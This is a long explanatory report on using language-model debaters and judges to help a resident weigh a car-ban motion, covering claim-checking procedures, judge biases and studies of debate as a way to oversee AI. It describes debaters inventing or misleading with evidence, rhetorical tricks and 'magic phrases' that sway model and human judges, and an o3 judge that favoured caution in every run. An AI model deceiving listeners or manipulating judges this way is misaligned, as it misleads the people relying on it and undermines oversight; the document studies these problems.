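If the motion were "Vaccines cause autism", a debater free to invent evidence might move listeners as far as an honest one. The experiments had no live opponent, whose rebuttals would probably help counter the invented evidence. An instruction to be accurate would weaken the false side a good deal, but that debater could still mislead with true facts or abandon its position halfway through. An organiser who sees a debater repeatedly abandon one side in testing should check again whether the motion is settled. None of the three car-ban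 positions is false as a whole, but each debater could defend its position with false claims, so all three should have the accuracy instruction.

### A procedure for checking claims

Debaters still make some false claims when instructed not to, so a different model should also check each speech. The program should hide from the checker which position the speech defends.

1. **Extract the claims.** The checker lists everything in the draft that evidence could confirm or refute. "Clean air matters more than the freedom to drive" is a value judgement, so the checker leaves it alone. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, a test of AI answers about political news, require each extracted claim to make sense on its own, be specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion and keep its original meaning.
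2. **Retrieve sources.** The checker searches the documents that all three debaters share, then the web. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models' accuracy depends on how they receive the additional information, so a few short, relevant passages are probably safer than a pile of full reports.
3. **Label each claim.** "Supported" means that a reliable source backs the claim and none of similar quality contradicts it. "Disputed" means that reliable sources disagree. "Unsupported" covers everything else, and the checker has to add whether a source contradicts the claim or it found no source at all.
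4. **Return the draft to the debater.** The debater can correct a claim, withdraw it or defend it with another source, once.
5. **Show the labels.** The resident sees each label beside the claim, with the passage behind it. The same labels go into the transcript that all three debaters read, so an opponent can use them.

The note on an "unsupported" label matters because it shows whether the source contradicts the claim or just doesn't confirm it. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), the source article contradicted 2.5% of the sentences in an average AI summary, while another 14.7% contained something that could not be confirmed from the article. A resident who took every "unsupported" label to mean "false" would often be wrong.

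The organiser should also limit the number of claims in each turn. Allowing four in each opening and three in each rebuttal or answer would limit the whole debate to 48. This prevents a debater from winning by making more claims than its opponents can realistically answer.

### How far to trust the labels

Models have become good at answering factual questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found an average accuracy of 88.1%, and about 95% for the best models. Judging a political claim made by an advocate is harder. Wilde and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with web access and compared its verdicts with those of expert fact-checkers on about 300 claims. It scored 0.69 on macro F1, a measure that weights true and false claims equally and has a maximum of 1. A checker that accepted every claim would have scored about 0.44.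 The checker tended to reject claims that the experts accepted, perhaps because the experts gave unclear claims the benefit of the doubt.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that models checked claims much more accurately when given the right sources. They tested 15 models, now dated, on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale. Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1. Web search helped GPT-4o greatly, but Gemini models did worse with it. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose to 0.90.

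However, each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was nearly always among those supplied, so the models mostly had to find the answer and copy it. This is a good reason to search published fact-checks first, but it is little evidence of how well a model can check a new claim about the resident's own city. The sources that the GPT models cited also leaned left, and according to Science Media Centre Spain, chatbots in a companion set of voter experiments were less accurate when arguing for right-wing candidates. An organiser should therefore count false claims and mistaken labels separately for each side.

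Newer models won't necessarily solve the problem. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 that measures how often models add unsupported claims even when they have the source document. The newest models from four leading companies had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%.

Even a fairly good checker will produce many false alarms, because most claims are true. Suppose that 8 of the 48 claims in the car-ban debate are false, close to the average rate that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A checker that catches three-quarters of false claims and wrongly flags a tenth of true ones will issue ten warnings, four of them wrong, and miss two false claims. Yet its macro F1 would be about 0.79, higher than that of Wilde and colleagues' checker. The resident therefore needs to see the source passage, and the debater gets a chance to contest a label.

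### Checking before or after display

Costello and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between preventing false claims and correcting them afterwards. When a model instructed to be accurate argued for a conspiracy, listeners' belief ended 4.6 points higher than it started. When the standard model was allowed to invent evidence and listeners were then corrected, belief ended 3.2 points lower than it started. Correction looks better on these figures, but it consisted of a written warning and a second conversation, held immediately afterwards, with a model that had the first model's instructions and full transcript. A label beside a speech the resident has already read is a much weaker correction, and she may never look at it.

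Checking claims before displaying them is the better default for a debate. It stops most false claims before they can persuade anyone, and it lets the debater repair its argument. It also delays each speech, although in the simultaneous rounds the program can check the second and third speeches while the resident reads the first. A greater danger is that the checker will remove a true claim without the resident knowing, so the program should never delete a claim itself. If the debater keeps a claim that the checker has labelled unsupported, the resident sees both the claim and the label.

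Some checking still has to happen afterwards, because a web search may take too long or an opponent may produce a source that shows that a label is wrong. When a label changes, the program should notify the resident at once. It should also list all the changes before she rereads her opening note, so that she doesn't base her final view on a figure that turned out to be wrong.

### A true statistic that misleads

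Suppose the debater for the ban drafts this sentence for its first rebuttal: "In the year after a neighbouring city banned cars from its centre, road injuries there fell by 60%." The city and all the figures in this example are invented. The checker extracts the claim and finds the police count in the shared documents. Injuries in the centre fell from 50 to 30, a drop of 40%. The checker labels the claim unsupported because a source contradicts it, and the debater changes the figure to 40%.

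The sentence is now true, but the same police report shows that injuries on the ring road around the centre rose from 60 to 78, so the total for both areas only fell from 110 to 108. A checker that looks only at the sentence will approve it, but a resident who reads about a 40% fall will probably conclude that the ban made the city's roads much safer, which these figures don't support.

The checker therefore also has to determine what a reader is likely to conclude from each supported claim, and whether the source supports that conclusion.

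| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the centre fell by 60% | 50 to 30, a fall of 40% | Unsupported: source contradicts it |
| Injuries in the centre fell by 40% | 50 to 30 | Supported |
| Implied: the ban made the city's roads much safer | Centre and ring road together, 110 to 108 | Unsupported: source contradicts it |

The resident sees the second claim with the note "Supported, but injuries on the ring road rose from 60 to 78." Almost every statistic leaves something out, so the checker should add such a note only when the missing fact would change the conclusion, and apply the same rule to all three debaters.

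An opponent is especially useful against this kind of claim. The debater for the status quo has the same police report and a strong reason to mention the ring road. But if it then claims that the ban pushed accidents there, the checker must label that unsupported too, because a rise from 60 to 78 in a single year could easily be chance and the report doesn't establish the cause.

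## Scoring a debate with a model judge

After the closing speeches, the resident may ask a model judge who won the car-ban debate. She could mean who argued better, who is right, or whom an audience would prefer. If the debater for the charge answers every objection and the debater for the ban dodges the question about the nurse, the charge wins on argument, but the ban could still be the better policy. An audience of commuters might vote for the status quo after hearing all three sides.

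The way to check a model judge's verdict depends on what the verdict is about. If it is about the quality of the arguments, the organiser can compare it with the verdicts of experienced human judges. If it is about which policy is right, there is no answer key, and a judge's accuracy on factual questions is little evidence of its accuracy on policy. If it is about which side an audience prefers, the organiser has to poll an audience. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) covers 108 American debates from the Intelligence Squared series, which used the same before-and-after audience vote as Project Debater's contest. In 30% of them, the two sides' gains differed by less than ten percentage points, so even a good predictor of audience votes would often name the wrong winner.

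People tend to mix up who argued better with who is right. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), five people rated each anonymised debate between a language model and a human expert. Their views tended to shift towards the side they had named as the winner. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have named that side the winner because they were coming to agree with it. Instructions to a model can cause the same confusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* included a judging prompt with instructions to evaluate the quality of the arguments and to decide which statement was correct. Asking for each verdict in a separate run is safer.

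### Hanson's proposal for policy debates

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using a model judge to help work out which policy is right. He argues that conventional wisdom about many policies conflicts with what experts know, and that experts who point this out face accusations of political bias. A language model asked directly usually repeats the conventional view, even though it has also learned many of the expert findings that contradict it. Its answers don't reflect the conflict until someone points it out. Hanson wants debaters to do this, and he expects a model that changes its position to attract less suspicion than a person would.

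His draft process has three cycles:

1. Two debaters agree on a policy claim and on a model to judge it. All three write an opening position of under about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
2. Each debater submits an analysis of under about 2,000 words, citing expert sources, by a deadline such as one day.
3. The judge replies with its own analysis and a new position.
4. The debaters and the judge go through two more cycles, with the debaters also updating their positions. The judge's last reply contains its verdict.

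Suppose the claim is that the city should charge private cars £10 a day, and the judge starts with a score of 45. One debater cites the Australian economists' support for congestion charges, and the judge moves to 70. The other replies that this support depended on lowering other taxes, whereas this city plans to build trams, and the judge moves back to 60. This record is the best feature of the proposal, because it shows which evidence changed the judge's score. But the organiser has to define the scale, because a score of 60 could mean a 60% chance that the charge would do more good than harm, or mild support for the charge.

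Hanson also suggests participants might agree in advance on a framework, such as economic efficiency, so they don't have to argue about it. That would settle much of what the resident cares about before the debate starts. A standard efficiency analysis treats £10 from a nurse the same as £10 from a surgeon, so the judge could find the charge efficient without considering whether it is fair.

One reader of the proposal thought that models are so easy to manipulate that debates would become "a game of magic phrases". Another expected the last speaker to have a major advantage. A third pointed out that all sides already accuse models of bias, and that nobody watching can trace how a model reached its verdict. Hanson's process partly answers the worry about the last speaker, since both debaters write to the same deadline and the judge replies only after reading both, but the program still has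 to place one analysis before the other in the judge's prompt.

Manipulation is harder to deal with, because a judge that no argument could persuade would be useless. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, consider this problem for legal disputes, where a judge should decide a case on its merits, not on the advocates' skill. They measure how much an advocate's quality changes the chance that a model judge agrees with a particular legal view while a rival advocate argues the opposite.

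An organiser can run a similar test by giving one position first to a strong debater and then to a weak one. Suppose the status quo wins 12 of 20 debates when the strong debater defends it and 4 of 20 when the weak one does. The results should differ like this if the judge was asked who argued better. If the judge was asked which policy is right, the difference is a bad sign, unless the weak debater left out evidence the judge needed.

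Rhetoric can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to anchor the judge's view. These rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

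### Do model judges agree with people?

Researchers compared models with people on more than 600 annotated debate speeches and found that larger models could approximate an individual person's judgments in some respects, but their overall judging still differed substantially from people's. The difference matters most when an organiser uses the scores themselves, because a judge that marks every speech two points too low can still pick the right winner but will fail speeches that deserve to pass. Judging single speeches also doesn't test whether a model can follow who answered whom, so a newer benchmark, shippy's *DebateFlow*, has models predict the winner and score both sides from a four-turn transcript.

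The largest recent comparison, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (November 2026), had models read both sides of whole political and economic debates from Debate.org, a website where people argued and readers voted on the winner. The models preferred the human winner in 56.9% of cases, compared with about half by chance. They chose left-wing participants in 61.3% of the eligible comparisons and right-wing ones in 32.7%, while human voters divided their wins much more evenly.

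The left-wing participants might have argued better, so the researchers also generated debates in which left-wing and right-wing speakers defended the same position for different reasons. A left-wing speaker might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing one because the state is overreaching. Models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing speaker's argument. In the car-ban debate, the debater for the status quo might do better by arguing that a charge would hurt cleaners than by arguing that the council shouldn't tell people how to travel.

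This lean depends on the judge's training, so changing the judge may change the winner. A small Qwen model trained further on political articles from Wikipedia showed a left-wing advantage of 13.1 points. The advantage disappeared when the model was instead trained on articles on the same subjects from Grokipedia, a rival online encyclopaedia.

The 56.9% match with Debate.org's voters is a good reason not to present a model's verdict as a forecast of what an audience would think. It doesn't prove that the models judged arguments badly, because the voters had biases of their own and the four models, from the Qwen and Llama families, are well behind today's best. The models preferred speakers with expert-level arguments in 61.1% of pairings, compared with 40.9% for speakers whose arguments showed little knowledge.

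A panel of judges from several companies may still not be neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chosen to cover a range of political leans, on three control texts. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, a clearly left-wing text averaged 50.1, a clearly right-wing one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5. The balanced text may have leaned slightly left. If it didn't, all three judges scored it too far left, and averaging their scores would not correct the error.

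### Scoring arguments as a graph

Comparing a model with people leaves open whether it followed the structure of the debate. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, compared models with a formal method called QuAD, short for Quantitative Argumentation Debate. QuAD treats a debate as a graph in which each argument can attack or support others. Every argument begins with a weight, which Sanayei and colleagues set at 0.5, and ends with a score between 0 and 1:

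- **No attackers or supporters:** the score is the starting weight.
- **Attackers only:** multiply the starting weight by (1 − the attacker's score), once for each attacker.
- **Supporters only:** multiply (1 − the starting weight) by (1 − the supporter's score), once for each supporter, and subtract the result from 1.
- **Both:** work out the attack and support results separately and take their average.

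Here is a small graph for the car-ban debate, with invented evidence:

| Argument | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: A ban would hurt shops | Main claim | 0.5625 |
| B: Most customers arrive by car | Supports A | 0.5 |
| C: Sales rose after a neighbouring city's ban | Attacks A | 0.25 |
| D: That city opened a tram line the same month | Attacks C | 0.5 |

Nothing attacks or supports B or D, so both stay at 0.5. D reduces C to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For A, the attack result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 and the support result is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, so A scores their average, 0.5625. Without D, C would stay at 0.5 and A would score 0.5. The point about the tram line therefore helps the claim about shops without mentioning shops, and a judge that only counted arguments on each side would miss this.

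Sanayei and colleagues had four models rank the arguments from 19 short debates and the play *Twelve Angry Men* by strength. The prompt gave the arguments as a numbered list, with no indication of which attacked or supported which. With a simple instruction, the average correlation between the models' rankings and QuAD's was only 0.11 on both sets, where 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.46 on the short debates and 0.35 on the play when the prompt included three worked examples and told the models to map the attacks and supports before ranking.

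Order and length both affected the results. Rearranging the arguments without changing how they were related lowered Llama 3 70B's correlation on the short debates from 0.45 to 0.34, even with the best instructions. With the simple instruction, the four models together did best on the shortest arguments. They also did better on the play's 11-argument act than on the acts with 33 and 39. The car-ban debate allows up to 48 factual claims.

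The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are very old, and today's would probably do much better. Another weakness is that the comparison gave every argument the same starting weight, so an unanswered attack such as "drivers would be sad" weakens a claim as much as a careful study does. A model that sensibly ignored the silly attack would be marked down. The method is more useful as an instruction, since models ranked arguments better when told to map the exchange first.

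### Models that answer neutrally and judge decisively

A model that calls the car-ban question debatable can still pick a side when it acts as the judge. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* with five models, all now dated, and about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. Each model first answered the questions directly and could say that both sides had a point. It then judged pairs of short answers, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. Finally, two copies debated for three rounds and a third judged the debate. The judges could always declare a tie.

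When models compared two answers to a controversial question instead of answering it themselves, their share of neutral responses fell by 79 to 96 percentage points, depending on the model. It fell by 35 to 75 points when they judged debates. Scoring each answer separately from 0 to 10 produced more ties than comparing the two, but still far fewer neutral responses than asking the models the question.

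Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality may be a facade. The numbers alone don't show this, because a judge can think without contradiction that a question is open and that one essay about it is better. GPT-4o gave very low scores to both a bare "yes" and a bare "no", which suggests that it was responding partly to the reasoning. But some of the judges' decisions look like opinions about the question. For example, the judges tended to choose "no" on scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections.

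Which models debated barely affected how often a judge declared a tie. GPT-4o declared one in 33% to 40% of debates, whichever of the five models argued, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8% to 11%. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that judges keep to their initial stance, but a steady rate of ties doesn't show that a judge chose the same side each time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* does report that a model judge's prior beliefs play a significant role in debates on subjective questions.

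An organiser should ask the judge for its own view of the motion before showing it the transcript. If the judge already favours the charge and then picks the debater who argued for it, the verdict is weak evidence about the quality of the arguments. The verdict would be more informative if the same judge picked the debater who defended the status quo.

### Order, length and style

Newer judges have less order bias, at least when they compare pairs of chatbot answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured it at 0.04 or less in five models, where 0 means no bias. Bias towards a particular style of writing was much larger, from 0.10 to 0.76. Length had no consistent effect. Three models preferred longer answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually recognised when an answer was incomplete, so they weren't judging by length alone.

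Debates may be harder to score because the last speaker can answer everyone and nobody can reply, which is a real advantage as well as a possible source of bias. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the judge favoured the second speaker in sequential debates, and t1mchee cites earlier work in which model judges chose the last speaker about 70% of the time. A bigger judge may not help much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen3 judges of increasing size, and only the step from the smallest to the next gave a clear improvement. Stronger judges had less order and length bias, but still had some.

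*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends making every comparison twice with the order reversed, and declaring a tie or asking a person if the verdict changes. It also suggests cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length, and judging by named criteria instead of asking which answer is better. Cutting a speech could remove its best rebuttal, so the word limits in the car-ban debate are a better solution. Reversing the order does not always help either. In *Judging the Judges*, it significantly hurt the performance of three of the five models on a set of deliberately misleading examples.

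For the car-ban debate, the program can change the order in which the judge reads the three openings, because the debaters wrote them at the same time. It can't reorder the rebuttals, because the judge would then read some of them before the speeches they answer. Testing the effect of speaking order on the rebuttals requires running the debate again in a different order.

More judges can help if they make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes added little when errors were correlated. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that panels usually helped, while debates among judges often hurt. It also found that written criteria made judges much more consistent.

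Even a unanimous panel of model judges can be wrong. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), leading models often agreed strongly when judging debates, partly because some came from the same family and had been trained on similar text. Accuracy estimates based on their agreement did not reliably match the official scores.

### A judge that always chose caution

t1mchee, who simulated a Cambridge Union debate in preparation for speaking in it, met several of these problems at once. The motion was that AI should be allowed to make decisions about human life. OpenAI's o3 wrote speeches for three speakers on each side, and t1mchee then told o3 to act as the Union's audience and say who won. The opposition, which argued for caution, won every time. t1mchee wrote the account with a model's help and gives the number of runs as 20 in one place and 15 in another.

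The judges' explanations often praised caution itself, so t1mchee concluded that the judges were biased toward the cautious conclusion. That is plausible, but no person judged the same transcripts, and o3 may have written better speeches for the cautious side. t1mchee also shuffled the speakers only within each team, and the opposition spoke last in every run, so some of its wins could come from order bias.

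t1mchee replaced the single question with a more elaborate system. One part scored each speech from 1 to 10 on qualities such as evidence and rebuttal. At first every speech got between 7.5 and 8.5 overall, so t1mchee described what each score meant and required at least two points between the best and worst speakers. This produces a spread even when the speeches are equally good.

In another part, GPT-4o listed the claims and rebuttals, and ordinary code turned them into points. GPT-4o recognised the opposition's rebuttals but mistook most of the proposition's rebuttals for new claims. t1mchee told it to look for rebuttals in both directions and warned that if it found ten or more from one side and none from the other, "you are doing it wrong". The instruction addresses an obvious fault but could also lead the model to find rebuttals that aren't there. A person could check for this by marking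 the rebuttals in a few transcripts.

The main verdict came from six votes. The program replaced names and sides with "Team A" and "Team B", and three judges voted. It then swapped the labels and collected three more votes. Engagement with the other side's arguments counted for 40%, argument quality for 30%, effective rebuttal for 20% and a coherent overall case for 10%. The judges were also told not to reward caution for its own sake.

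After these changes the proposition won some debates, though "not even most of the time". t1mchee gives no win rate, and made several changes at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. More varied results aren't necessarily more accurate, and a judge that has just read a warning about caution may overcorrect. Any judge can tell from the speeches which team wants AI to make the decisions, although t1mchee says that hiding the labels left the judge unaware of which side was which. Hiding labels removes the influence of names, and swapping them tests for a preference between A and B, but neither changes who speaks last.

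### How one label can decide the winner

The code that adds up the points uses these values:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Claim backed by evidence from a named source | 3 |
| Claim backed by ethical or logical reasoning | 2 |
| Claim with no support | 1 |
| Extra for a specific claim | 1 |
| Rebuttal that answers a claim's logic and undermines it (a "demolition") | 2 to the rebutter; the claim's points are halved |
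| Strong rebuttal: direct, with new information | 1.5 to the rebutter |
| Partial rebuttal | 0.5 to the rebutter |
| New claim by the final speaker | Half its usual points |

Suppose the debater for the ban makes two specific claims with evidence, worth 4 points each, and one bare assertion worth 1, for a total of 9. The debater for the charge makes one specific claim with evidence, worth 4, and one argument from principle, worth 2, for a total of 6.

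One of the ban's claims is that road injuries in the neighbouring city's centre fell by 40% after it banned cars. The debater for the charge replies that injuries on the ring road rose from 60 to 78. The result depends on how the model labels this reply:

| Label | Ban | Charge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 2 = 8 | Charge |
| Strong rebuttal | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 | Ban |

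The reply is direct and contains new information, so the choice between the labels depends on whether it undermines the claim. Either answer is defensible, because injuries in the centre did fall, but the fall no longer shows that the ban made the city's roads much safer. A model can therefore answer yes because it leans towards the charge, or no because it leans towards the ban, without making an obvious mistake.

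t1mchee writes that the arithmetic decides and that no model votes on the winner. In this example, a single yes or no from a model decides it. The method is still better than a plain verdict, because the resident can find that answer and disagree with it.

The point values also create some odd incentives. Five unsupported assertions earn more than one specific claim with evidence, so the limits on factual claims in the car-ban debate are useful. An invented study with a named source earns as much as a real one, unless the organiser gives no points for a claim when the fact-checker finds a source that contradicts it. "Clean air matters more than the freedom to drive" earns fewer points than a traffic statistic, although the motion depends largely on value judgements.

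t1mchee chose these numbers without testing them against human verdicts. With the demolition label, any bonus above 1 point is enough for the charge to win. An organiser should therefore run the annotation several times, try other reasonable values, and call the debate undecided if the winner keeps changing.

### A verdict for the resident

For the car-ban debate, the organiser could use three models from different companies as judges, first asking each for its own view of the motion. The program then labels the debaters A, B and C. Each model judges the transcript six times, once for each way of assigning those letters to the three positions, which gives 18 verdicts. Each time, the model has to list the important claims that nobody answered before it names the debater who argued best or declares a tie.

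Suppose the charge gets ten verdicts, the ban gets five, and three are ties. If all ten came from two models that favoured a charge beforehand, the result mostly reflects that preference. If some came from a model that preferred the status quo, the result is more credible. The resident should see this breakdown, along with a second set of verdicts from a debate with the speaking order reversed.

If the resident only wants to understand the issue, she can ignore who won and read the list of unanswered claims. It might show that the debater for the ban never said who would pay for the nurse's taxi, and she could then ask the council. After 24 simulations, t1mchee similarly found the map of which arguments kept surviving rebuttal more useful than the predicted result.

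## Testing whether listeners judge better after a debate

A verdict from model judges would not show the organiser whether the resident understands the question better after the debate. Researchers usually test this by asking people the same question before and after a debate. Suppose the question is whether shop sales rose in a neighbouring city after it banned cars. Each participant answers yes or no and rates their confidence from 0 to 100, reads two models arguing for opposite answers, then answers again. Other participants follow the same steps with consultancy, in which they read a single adviser instead of a debate. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, because a real user wouldn't know whether to trust it.

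If listeners' accuracy rises from 50% to 60% after debates but stays at 50% after consultancy, having the speakers oppose each other probably helped. Scoring accuracy requires someone to know the right answer, so in a debate about banning cars, the test can cover only the factual claims.

### Hiding the evidence from the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early success. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Two models with the full story debated for three rounds, each defending one of two possible answers. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

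The judge can't read the story, so any improvement over 60% has to come from the speakers. A judge who could read it would look up the answer, and the experiment would measure reading comprehension. Hiding the story also imitates the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind in 2018, in which an AI system knows things its supervisor doesn't.

But hiding the story also creates nearly ideal conditions for debate. The judge lacks a fact, a debater can quote it, and a program marks every quotation that matches the story word for word. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct. The debaters also had more information than the judge but no greater reasoning ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that when nothing was hidden, earlier experiments with model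 judges found little benefit from debate over asking the judge directly. In the car-ban debate, the resident can look up the bus timetable herself, and no quotation can establish how much the nurse's journey home should count.

Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This is surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. The resident's interjections may still serve a purpose, because she asks about the nurse to find out how each position would treat someone she cares about, which the experiment didn't measure.

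### People who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* moved the test from stories the judges hadn't read to COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. The researchers recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o, now a very old model, debated each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. Both could cite sources, including unreliable ones that supported the wrong answer.

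| Group | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. The paper's summary gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are the differences between debate and consultancy after the sessions. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse. The difference for sceptics could easily be due to chance.

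Consultancy did most of its harm when a wrong adviser contradicted a judge whose initial answer was correct. In those sessions, only 49% of judges kept their correct answer. At least in the mainstream group, judges abandoned a correct answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

Debate also improved calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. The researchers measured it with the Brier score. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it is right and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it is wrong. Lower averages are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges' average score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser. After consultancy, they scored worse than if they had always said 50%.

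The comparison has a serious weakness because the researchers didn't assign people to the two conditions at random. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average and had already practised the task. They were only slightly more accurate at the start than the consultancy group, but careful people may benefit more from hearing two sides. The seven-point gain within the debate sessions doesn't depend on this comparison, though some of it could come from thinking about a claim for 11 minutes.

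The researchers also had models judge the debates. As an ordinary judge, GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate, about the same as people. When the prompt gave it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters were given these details too. This improvement is odd, because the model was imitating a particular person, often a sceptic. The personal details didn't make its verdicts more like people's. After debates, the ordinary judge agreed with the human participants 67.9% of the time and the judge with personal details 66.1%, so an organiser can't use such a judge as a substitute for asking residents.

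The climate results are only supplementary evidence because no people took part. Models judged about 180 claims, about four-fifths of them true. A correct adviser improved their judgments, and a wrong one made them much worse. Debate gave more consistent results, but they still depended on who spoke first.

### Facts that few people know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is a larger and more recent study, with 507 participants and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only funded research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks nobody ever built a supersonic passenger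 plane will naturally choose the false statement.

Each person judged a single debate, which avoids the practice effects of the COVID-19 experiment. Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who had consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73, a bigger increase than in the debate group.

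The 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate helps. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The consultancy group also had to exchange messages with its adviser, whereas the debate group only read.

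Two other groups read debates in the same way, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points before they discussed the debates. Neither gain was statistically significant alone. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people corrected a mistake and 25 abandoned a right answer, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than sixteen, and it is close to the seven points in the COVID-19 experiment.

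The researchers also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. A fourth group read a debate on one statement, then answered a question about another statement on the same subject, and was right 58.4% of the time. The researchers concluded that the benefit transfers, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. It was also not significantly different from the main group's 57.6%, but the interval for that difference ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The experiment was too small to detect most plausible differences, so whether the benefit transfers remains unclear.

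Most model judges were no more accurate after a debate. When the prompt assigned no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but two Gemini models and GPT-4o barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two models improved when the prompt told them to hold a particular view of the subject beforehand. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon correct answers. All of these models are now out of date, but the result is still a good reason not to use model judges in place of human listeners when testing whether a debate informs people.

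Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because the adviser is wrong half the time and argues to win. Without a debate platform, a resident would probably ask an ordinary chatbot designed to give a correct and balanced answer, and none of these experiments compared debate with that.

### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

In the experiments described so far, the debaters argued to win, but the researchers gave neither side a special advantage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* gave one side an advantage in debates about four detective stories, where one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches using anchoring, extra length, jargon or fallacies. The anchored speeches kept returning to the facts that the side had chosen for its opening. The longer speeches added a reason as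 well as words. The instructions for fallacies gave "We can either stop using cars or destroy the earth" as an example of a false choice.

Each trick appeared equally often on the right and wrong sides, so if the tricks had no effect, judges would have chosen the side using them about half the time. They chose it 59% of the time, the 8.6-point shift described earlier. The estimates for the separate tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment can't show which trick sways judges most. People were also poor at noticing the tricks. They reported bias in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the unaltered ones.

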